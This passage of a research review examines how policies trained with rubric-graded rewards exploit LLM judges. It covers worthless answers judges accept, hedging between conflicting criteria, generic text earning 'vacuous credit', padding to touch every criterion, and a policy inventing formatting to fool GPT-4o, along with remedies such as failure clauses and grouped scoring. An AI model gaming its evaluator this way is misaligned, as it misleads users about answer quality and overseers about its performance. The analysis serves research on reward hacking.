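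In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a related calculation on mathematics problems. Their judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the policy wrote it before reinforcement learning by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first pattern in only 6 of those runs. Exploitation occurred on hard problems, of which the original model solved about 17%, but never on easy ones, of which it solved about 76%. This fits the inequality, since an exploit has to earn more reward than honest attempts do.

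Lyu and colleagues first had to train the policy to produce the patterns, because it almost never did so by itself. Hedges probably don't need this step, since chat models routinely qualify their answers. In the main runs, a pattern became common only if the judge was expected to accept at least 1.92 responses containing it among the 256 in a training step. If a judge credited half of all hedges, a policy that hedged in 1.5% of its responses would reach that level. The threshold may differ for rubrics, where other criteria also affect the score.

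### Where conflicting criteria come from

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a machine-generated rubric that contradicts itself. The task was to decide whether a clip was humorous, and the correct label was "not humour". Three permanent criteria were written as if the clip was funny, while two criteria a model had added rewarded arguing that it wasn't. An answer that argued both sides could have earned credit from both groups.

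When the model next revised the rubric, it copied its own two criteria word for word and reversed their signs, so each criterion and its copy cancelled out for every response. This kind of conflict removes part of the difference in score between good and bad answers, which leaves GRPO less to learn from, but it doesn't reward hedging. The example shows that both kinds of conflict can occur, but not how common they are.

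Ordinary advice on writing rubrics could also produce a conflict. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) recommends that each criterion test one thing and that writers split most criteria containing "and". Its example safely separates two facts, that George Washington was the first US president and that he served two terms. But if a writer split "recommends same-day assessment for a baby under three months and home care for an older child who is well" and dropped the conditions, the results would be close to the two 5-point criteria above. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns against splitting too literally and recommends the smallest unit that is still meaningful, which for conditional advice includes the condition.

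Grading each criterion independently keeps a good impression on one from raising the score on the next, but it also lets the judge credit two opposed recommendations without comparing them. The grading instructions in *QUBRIC* (2026) say that the score on one item must not influence another, and those in *Autorubric* (2026) also tell the judge to evaluate each criterion independently. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) show the judge only the response and a single criterion, without the user's question.

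A separate criterion could forbid contradictions, but in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted by type, the category that includes such criteria carried only 3.6% of the weight. In a 10-point rubric, that would be about a third of a point, far less than the 5 points the second recommendation may earn.

### Generic text in place of required content

Fan and Yoon come closest to measuring how generic text earns credit. In the stent example described earlier, their judge counted a remark about regional guidelines as asking where the patient lived. They call this *Vacuous Credit*, which occurs when the judge scores a criterion highly although the response entirely omits the information or action the criterion requires. Their examples of text that earns it include empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications. Vacuous Credit differs from counting implied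 content as stated, because the missing content need not follow from anything in the response.

They express the share of the reward that comes from Vacuous Credit as

$$v=\frac{1}{P}\sum_k w_k\,m_k\,e_k$$

where $P$ is the number of points available and $w_k$ the weight of criterion $k$. The judge's verdict $m_k$ is 1 if it gives credit, and $e_k$ is 1 if the response omits the required content altogether. The sum covers only criteria that ask for specific information or a specific action.

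In their deletion test, GPT-4o-mini kept 82% of the credits it had awarded even after the required content was removed, which gives a rough idea of $q$. If this judge credited hedges at the same rate, hedging would earn more credit on average than committing to one position for any $p$ between 0.18 and 0.82. The true rate is probably lower, because the test used only responses that had already received credit. The test also measured omission, not hedging between two positions.

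Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. The training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges declined. Vacuous Credit persisted throughout, but that doesn't show it caused the decline, and other false credits could have contributed. They also replayed saved groups of responses and found that withdrawing one such credit could turn a response's advantage from positive to negative.

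Other results suggest that some kinds of vagueness don't raise the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how different edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed the reward. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while naming only the topic lowered it by 0.4. A paraphrase with the same meaning moved it by about 1 point. The full answers may already have earned whatever generic text can earn, which would reconcile this result with the deletion test. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points. An answer that names two specific courses of action and chooses neither could therefore score well under this kind of reward, although the experiment did not test such an answer.

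### Capping credit by the evidence

Fan and Yoon's remedy, as described earlier, credits each criterion with the lowest of three scores, for satisfaction, coverage and support. For a rubric without penalties, the rubric part of the reward is

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\rho_k}{\sum_k w_k},\;U\right)\cdot\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the lowest of the three scores for criterion $k$. $U$ measures how well the response's claims as a whole are supported, and $Q$ is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. All of them lie between 0 and 1.

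The reward handles missing content better than it handles hedging. The response about the feverish child mentions both assessment and home care, so a lenient judge could give it full coverage for both criteria. If the judge then notices the contradiction and sets $Q$ to zero, the hedge's reward falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the same reward a perfectly coherent answer earns by committing to one recommendation. To lower the hedge's reward further, the judge would have to withhold satisfaction or support for one of the recommendations, or lower $U$.

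As another safeguard, the training data pairs each prompt with another that differs in one relevant fact, such as whether the patient is 40 or 60, and each version has its own rubric. A generic answer that ignores the patient's age should miss the criteria that depend on it, but an answer that gives advice for both ages could still meet those criteria in both versions.

The clearest results come from PubMedQA, a test in which the model reads the abstract of a medical study and answers a question with yes, no or maybe. A noncommittal answer counts as correct only when "maybe" is the right label. The table shows the percentage of 500 questions each policy answered correctly. Fan and Yoon also tried three other versions of the training algorithm without their evidence checks, and the fourth column shows the best one.

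| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Best other algorithm | Fan and Yoon's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

The gains over GRPO are large, up to 20.4 points, but most of them came from changing the algorithm. The remaining differences amount to nine, one and six questions, and each policy had only one training run. On HealthBench-Hard, the method beat GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but another algorithm slightly outperformed it for Qwen3-4B. The evidence checks may have helped, but these results don't show that the policies had been hedging or that they stopped.

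### Graders that receive several guesses

There is little direct evidence that model graders reward multiple answers, and most of it comes from short factual questions, where the grader compares the response with a reference answer. Under the grading instructions in *SealQA* (2025), correct responses must "fully contain the important information" in the reference answer, and hedging and guessing are allowed under a condition. A list of guesses that includes the right name contains that information, so the grader must decide whether to penalize the wrong names.

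Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, tightened instructions of this kind. They had a grader mark each response in a set ten times, then read the responses whose verdicts varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were among the patterns that produced inconsistent verdicts. Under the new instructions, a response may mention several candidate answers but must eventually commit to one. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct. A response that offers three possible pairs of names, one of them right, counts as not attempted.

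Haas and colleagues explain that the rule keeps models from earning credit by listing guesses. The change is a precaution, since they do not report how often the earlier grader had accepted such lists. In their published example of a hedge, the grader was unsure whether the response was an attempt at all.

One training run used a grader with rules on hedging. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, trained four models with four reward mixtures each, and one of the 16 policies learned to exploit its judge, GPT-4o. On questions outside the training data, the judge marked 31.3% of this policy's answers as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Lists of guesses can't explain the difference, because a list with a correct guess would have contained the reference answer. The policy had learned to use headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections.

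Vague answers can also score well when a metric checks only for unsupported claims. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) asks models to answer questions from a document, and one of its examples concerns the reasons for a fall in revenue. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" doesn't contradict the document, but it doesn't give the user those reasons. The benchmark therefore has judges disqualify responses that don't sufficiently address the request, even if they are accurate.

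Another part of the same benchmark, on questions about images, counts a response as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts no known facts. Grok 4 and GPT-5 covered the essential facts at similar rates, 57.8% and 59.9%, but Grok 4 met both conditions in 25.7% of cases and GPT-5 in 44.1%. Most contradictions in the published examples are plain errors rather than hedges, but the rule would also stop a response from earning full credit by listing incompatible answers.

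(The "hedging rate" that Cheng and colleagues report is something else, the share of questions a model declines to answer. GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions in their test of factual recall and o3 only 1.9%. GPT-5 was right less often overall, 55.7% against 57.0%, but more often when it did answer, 64.3% against 58.2%. Declining costs points under the first measure and can gain them under the second.)

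The calculation shows when rubric training would reward hedging between conflicting criteria, and the deletion test suggests that some judges are lenient enough for this to happen. But none of these experiments tracked how often a policy hedged as training went on, so they don't show whether policies learn to do it much.

### Telling a conditional answer from an evasive one

The best answer to an ambiguous question may cover several possibilities. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives the example "What is huli?", with criteria that reward a response for addressing more than one meaning. Huli is both a people of Papua New Guinea and a Hawaiian word for turning, so an answer that picks one meaning may be useless to the user. Some tasks explicitly require several answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), policies have to produce a set number of distinct candidates, and the reward depends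 on how many are correct. These answers aren't evasive, because the user knows they are lists of candidates.

Penalizing every hedge would be a mistake because some caveats are necessary. The grading instructions in *Jagged Judges* (2026) define hedging as the inclusion of opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, and use a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Such a scale measures how much a response hedges but can't distinguish a necessary caveat from an evasion.

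A better test is whether the response tells the reader how to choose. If the parent doesn't give the child's age, a useful answer might ask for it, or say that a feverish baby under three months needs to be seen today, while an older child who is alert and drinking can usually stay at home. The vague hedge mentions the same two options but doesn't help the parent choose between them. If the parent has already said the baby is eight weeks old, even the conditional answer is evasive.

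A criterion can be worded to separate these cases. The table shows the verdicts that a careful judge should reach.

| Age in the question | Criterion | Vague hedge | Conditional answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Discusses when to seek care | Met | Met |
| Not given | Says which children need assessment today and which can stay at home. Not met if the response mentions both options without saying when each applies. | Not met | Met |
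| Eight weeks | Tells the parent that this baby needs assessment today. Not met if the response leaves the choice open. | Not met | Not met |

The last two criteria each end with a condition that cancels the credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls such a condition a *failure clause* and attaches one to each group of related criteria. In the edited clinical answers, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points. The reward instead fell by 1.4 points when the criteria were grouped without failure clauses, and by 5.8 under the full method, which adds the clauses and rewrites each group. The judge evidently took the clauses into account, at least on answers that no policy had optimized to get around them.

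Longer criteria can be harder to grade correctly. The second criterion in the table has two parts, and the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was crediting a response that met only part of a compound criterion. Splitting the criterion would bring back the conflict, so the writer has to rely on the judge to enforce both parts.

Developers can also look for loose criteria before training. Tkachenko and colleagues use a language model to flag criteria that an evasive or weak response could satisfy, then remove them. They also remove criteria that a weaker model's responses meet clearly more often than a stronger model's. A policy trained on their rubrics scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the best competing method, but that gain reflects the whole procedure, not just the filtering.

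Fan and Yoon instead rewrite criteria during training. In their example, "considers the patient's location" becomes "asks for the patient's location", so a remark about regional guidelines no longer earns credit. They revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria. Keeping the original wording and weights lowered the score on HealthBench-Hard by 3.17 points, while removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.22. But a new policy trained on the finished rubric from the start scored only 9.04, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO on the original rubric and 13.02 for the full method. They suggest that the revisions helped because they matched the errors the policy was making at the time. Each configuration was run only once, so the differences could also be due to chance.

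Strict rubric wording can also make a policy commit too readily. If the prompt doesn't settle the matter and the rubric cancels credit for every answer that leaves the question open, the policy's best strategy is to pick the more likely position and state it confidently. With $p$ at 0.6, it would be wrong for four parents in ten. The scoring formula treats both errors alike, but an unnecessary visit to the doctor does much less harm than keeping a seriously ill baby at home.

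## Padding answers to touch every plausible criterion

*Padding* means adding material because some criterion may reward it, whether or not the reader needs it. The policy doesn't see the rubric, so a longer answer is more likely to include whatever the rubric rewards. A perfectly accurate judge would avoid the false credits that weak judges give, but it would still give full marks to an answer that meets every criterion and buries its one useful sentence under two pages of correct but unnecessary advice.

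### With the rubric and without it

The clearest case is the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Their panel of three leading models compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. In a *rubric-free comparison*, where judges see two responses and no rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, but they picked different winners on 312 of these. In 304 of those 312, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

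The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges rated the trained policy higher for completeness but lower overall. Its average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

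The rubric-free instructions favored concise answers. Graders had to rate conciseness before giving an overall rating, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it is effectively a short general rubric, and different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

The correctness score also depends on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more. A longer answer can therefore lose points even if its claims are just as reliable on average. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight stages of training. As the policy met more of the criteria that require content, its answers to the same prompt contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of incorrect claims hardly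 changed (−0.01). The extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims, but they still give a patient more false statements to read.

The untrained model beat the trained one in all four main runs. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge therefore cut the loss by more than half in both fields. The science policy trained with it nearly matched the untrained model's rating, though it won only 37.6% of its comparisons.

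The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics are written by physicians. In comparisons with a clear winner, the panel preferred the trained policy 68% of the time when judging with the rubric, and the untrained model 57% of the time when judging without it. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. Answers also grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

### What the criteria ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics required too much content and prohibited too few faults. A *presence criterion* rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. An *absence criterion* requires it to be free of a fault, such as a false statement. They had a language model sort 12,956 medical criteria and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest on criteria that fit neither type. The table shows how often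 the policy trained with the strong judge met each type.

| What the criterion checks | Type | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Clear style or format | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
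| Mentions a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids a named fault | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no false statements | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Disclaimers increased most. They are also the easiest content to add, because "consult a healthcare provider" fits almost any medical answer. Among the criteria about medical content, the policy improved least on specific facts, although these carried half the weight. Overall, the share of presence criteria it met rose by 14.9 percentage points, while the share of absence criteria it met fell by 2 points.

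The imbalance is hard to avoid when writing a rubric. An expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer can be misleading, repetitive or subtly wrong. *RubricArmor* gives a minimal example in which a response names Paris as the capital of France but adds that Paris is in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks.

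In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often medical rubrics overlook an added error. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to benchmark questions and had another model insert a single error of a known type, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. The same judge then graded both versions with the same rubric. Twelve reviewers with clinical training examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80.3% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

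The original and altered answers most often tied. On HealthBench, the original outscored the altered answer with probability 0.599, counting ties as half, where 0.5 is chance. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the rubrics did barely better than chance. One answer with a hundredfold overdose scored almost the same as the safe answer. The reviewers agreed that wrong doses and thresholds matter, but the rubrics were especially bad at detecting them.

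Presence criteria can catch some errors, such as a wrong dose when a criterion names the correct one. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that check specific facts, and the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. Presence criteria don't catch errors in padding, because padding consists of extra material that the rubric never mentions.

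Adding criteria that check for the absence of errors is only a partial remedy. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error to the rubric, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented studies and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But the criteria specified what kind of error to look for, and the judge also frequently flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones.

*RubricArmor* looks for missing criteria before training. One model writes a response that earns full marks despite a serious defect, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric until the response loses points. This repeats for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of response pairs, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better response 70.1% of the time, while the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. The method in *Chasing the Tail*, which compares two strong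 responses and turns their differences into new criteria, reached 74.0%. The repaired rubrics may have done better because a deliberately flawed response shows what to rule out, while good responses mostly suggest more things to include.

### Coverage and appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal but attributes it to how the reward combines the criteria. Its main experiments trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical rubrics, with a weighted sum as the reward. The researchers repeated each main run with three random seeds, which Mahmoud did not do for any run.

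They evaluated the policies on two kinds of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each question, most of which ask for particular content. *Appropriateness* is the score on 34 general criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The training reward included neither set, but the criteria it did include closely resemble the coverage criteria.

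Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, so a developer who tracked only that score would have seen steady progress, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell with an 8-billion-parameter policy, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers retrained the smaller policy and tested it every 50 steps on a sample of prompts, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test.

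The problem is clearest with the shortest prompts. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." Physicians had attached two criteria to this case. Under the first, the answer should give suitably urgent advice and avoid an emergency referral so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent. Under the second, the answer must ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained policy's answer was 10,890 characters long and met neither criterion.

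DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores. On HealthBench's test of judges, it agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1), but it did worse on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). All three judges recorded a fall in appropriateness, though its size depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.6-luna as judge, the score fell from 33.7 before training to 14.4 after, while with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, it fell from 78.0 to 69.8.

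### How easy points replace the important ones

A weighted sum or average is still the default way to combine criteria, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes. The weakness of a sum is that a response can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, as it could for a missing dose under the bicarbonate rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this *compensation*.

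Suppose the parent says that the feverish baby is eight weeks old. The rubric gives 10 points for saying that the baby needs assessment today. It gives 3 points each for six other things: naming warning signs, explaining how to reach urgent care, and advice on fluids, clothing, room temperature and using a thermometer. The total is 28. Consider three answers:

- The *short answer* tells the parent to have the baby seen today, names the warning signs and explains how to reach urgent care. It earns 16 points, a reward of 0.57.
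- The *evasive answer* covers all six smaller items but never says that the baby needs to be seen. It earns 18 points, a reward of 0.64.
- The *padded answer* covers everything, but the advice to see a doctor comes on the second page. It earns all 28 points, a reward of 1.0.

The weighted sum ranks the most useful answer last. The evasive answer outscores it because high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others, and the padded answer outscores it because no criterion penalizes the delay that padding causes. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the other.

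The edited clinical answers described earlier show that real rubrics create similar incentives. Mentioning one more medical term raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. If the two effects add up, an answer with both edits gains about 6 points. Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion had asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points, presumably because it satisfied criteria by accident, as padding is meant to. Developers can run this test before training, since it needs only the rubric, the judge and some answers from the untrained model.

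### Length, judge, data and distance from the starting model

The researchers tested several possible causes of the fall in appropriateness besides compensation. The table shows the most informative runs with the 4-billion-parameter policy. The rows on grouping and the added criterion are explained below.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
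| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, moderate KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Sum, one appropriateness criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
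| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, appropriateness criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
| ProRubric, moderate KL penalty (0.01) | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this run alone doesn't rule out length as the cause of the low appropriateness scores. A comparison between runs is stronger evidence against this explanation, because the policy trained on one overall rating wrote answers nearly as long as the weighted-sum policy's but scored more than ten points higher on appropriateness.

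Length does affect rubric scores, and evaluators have begun to correct for it. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same cases, measured how much the scores rose with length, and used that slope to adjust the scores of ten models. Asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so they treat the adjusted scores as a rough check. HealthBench scores now often come with a correction too. As the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes it, the adjusted score is

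$$s_{\text{len}}=s-c\,(\ell-2000)$$

where $s$ is the ordinary score between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is the length of the answer in characters, and $c$ is a constant for each benchmark. On HealthBench Hard, every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 cost 7.8 points out of 100. KMed-31B, a medical model, wrote about 4,100 characters on average there, and GPT-5.6-sol about 1,700. Their adjusted scores are 25.3 and 41.2. Undoing the correction puts them at roughly 42 and 39, so it reverses their order.

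Such a correction discourages padding on a leaderboard, but it treats necessary and unnecessary paragraphs alike. All the rubric-trained policies in the table above lost some reward for responses longer than 4,096 tokens, but the typical padded answer was well below that limit. None of the runs penalized every extra character, so it is unclear how a policy would respond to such a penalty.

The ranking of the policies stayed nearly the same when other judges did the evaluation. But every policy in these experiments was trained with the same judge, Doubao-mini, so exploitation of its mistakes may have contributed to the results. The share of the physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite accepted but DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5% for the untrained model's answers to about 45% for the trained policy's. Mahmoud's experiment partly addresses this concern, because the reversal there occurred with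 a training judge that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate sample responses from the same collection, without reinforcement learning. Each sample was the best of six according to its rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's score, so neither the prompts nor imitating responses that the rubrics favour is enough to cause the fall.

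A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the model it started as. With the weighted sum as the reward, a moderate penalty reduced coverage and left appropriateness low. A strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but the policy kept only 1.8 of its 5.5 points of additional coverage. The penalty mainly prevented the policy from learning, much as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models.

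In another run, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and deducted a little for unnecessary tests. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3, which doesn't fit well with the idea of compensation. In the fever example, tripling the weight of the main criterion would raise the short answer to 0.75 and lower the evasive answer to 0.38, removing the incentive to leave out the decision, but the padded answer would still earn 1.0. If the trained policies mostly write padded answers, reweighting should have little effect, as happened here. In the researchers' main example, an emergency, the trained policy told the user to call 911 only after 2,165 characters.

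### Grouping criteria that have to hold together

The researchers' own remedy, *ProRubric*, divides each rubric into two to five groups that correspond to stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the response meets every criterion in it. With $W_k$ for the total weight of group $k$, and $q_i$ equal to 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

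Isolated easy points then lose most of their value. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets each of the first three half the time, independently. Meeting the fourth completes the group one time in eight, so it adds an eighth of the group's weight on average, compared with a quarter if the criteria were simply summed. If the policy meets each of the first three 90% of the time, meeting the fourth adds 73% of the group's weight on average. The reward therefore encourages the policy to finish a group it has nearly mastered.

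Each group also ends with one of the failure clauses described earlier, which can cancel all of the group's points. In the fever example, one group could contain the decision, the warning signs and the route to urgent care (16 points), and another could contain the four items of home advice (12 points). A failure clause could cancel the first group's points if the advice to see a doctor comes after general information.

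| Answer | Weighted sum | Decision weighted three times as much | Grouped | Grouped, with failure clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Evasive | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Padded | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.43 |

Grouping deals with the evasive answer, but only the failure clause lowers the reward for the padded one.

ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0, recovering a little under 40% of the loss. With the larger policy, it recovered about half, ending at 45.8. When told that the baby had a fever, the ProRubric policy gave a 5,277-character answer that met both physicians' criteria.

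Most of this gain doesn't depend on ProRubric's wording. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them reached 34.9, and removing most of the failure clauses from ProRubric lowered its score to 34.5, a difference small enough to be chance. The simplest alternative, a judge that read the original checklist and gave one overall rating, did just as well, with a score of 36.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* had also found this method best. Putting every criterion into a single group reached 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. In about two thirds of the sampled response groups, every response then had the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups.

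ProRubric's answers were still three times as long as the untrained model's. The researchers point out that group scores are still added together, so material that completes another group still raises the total. The clauses may also encourage length. One published rubric, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, combines 32 criteria into four groups. Its failure conditions include omitting CT imaging of both regions and ending without a summary of the safety message, so an answer has to include more material to avoid them.

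A moderate KL penalty worked much better with ProRubric than with the sum. The ProRubric policy kept a 3.9-point gain in coverage and scored 48.0 for appropriateness, with answers averaging 4,900 characters. It may be the most useful compromise between coverage and appropriateness in the table, although the researchers chose to emphasize this range of penalties only after seeing the results.

Others have replaced the sum for related reasons:

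- *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of which criteria depend on which, and reduces the credit for a criterion when the response fails one of its prerequisites.
- Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a statistical model from educational testing that estimates a response's quality from the pattern of its verdicts. Their policy met 1.7 percentage points more of the test criteria than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and 2.8 to 5.6 points more of the hard ones.

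The last result is a gain in coverage, so it doesn't show whether the answers became less padded.

### Missing penalties or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing penalties, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the points. The evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, because they observed changes during training without varying the rubrics. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest reweighting the criteria or adding negative ones as a next step. The later experiments include both changes.

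Missing penalties and additive scoring each seem to account for part of the problem. Grouping the same criteria word for word recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, which should not have happened if missing penalties were the only cause. Additive scoring doesn't seem to be the only cause either, because the weighted-sum policy recovered 8.2 points when the researchers added one criterion asking the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. ProRubric with the added criterion recovered 17.1 points, about the total of the two separate gains.

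The added criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check, so the policy was partly trained on what the evaluation measures, and the researchers do not credit this gain to ProRubric. The training judge also applied the criterion poorly. DeepSeek reviewed a sample of the judge's rejections and found that 52% of those on the untrained model's answers were unwarranted. The criterion mostly penalized length. It still improved appropriateness without reducing coverage, so it has one of the smallest trade-offs of any remedy tested.

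The evidence for additive scoring also has a weakness. The researchers asked the judge for one verdict per group of criteria, or one rating for the whole checklist, instead of combining its separate verdicts differently. A judge that reads an answer as a whole may mark it down for being bloated even though no criterion mentions length. In that case, the new format would have helped by penalizing bloat, and the change in arithmetic would have mattered less.

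The edited answers give some reason to suspect this. If the judge noticed that an answer had lost its key recommendation, the group of criteria covering that recommendation should have failed, and the reward should have dropped by many points. It fell by only 0.8 points with the grouped criteria and 2.2 with ProRubric. Perhaps the judge inferred the missing advice from the rest of the answer, or perhaps most of those groups had already failed and had no points left to lose.

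*From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared several formulas for weighting and averaging them. None was consistently better than the others, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than the choice of formula. But it evaluated existing responses, and a formula that ranks those well can still reward padding once a policy trains on it. The formulas were also all averages, and none required every criterion in a group to be met.

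A cleaner experiment would have the judge grade each criterion separately, then train one policy on the sum of the verdicts and another on a grouped score that a program computes from the same kind of verdicts. If the grouped policy still did better, the difference would be due to how the verdicts were combined. Until someone runs this experiment, the case that additive scoring is a cause is good but incomplete, and developers have reason to change both the criteria and how they combine them.

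### Where a longer answer is better

Padding did the most damage in medicine. The researchers trained separate policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, and evaluated all four on general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition. Two judges also compared answers without a rubric. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties.

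| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, training on a weighted sum improved the answers by every measure. On dialogue tasks, both judges preferred the trained policy even though appropriateness fell slightly. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but suggest that the policy may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

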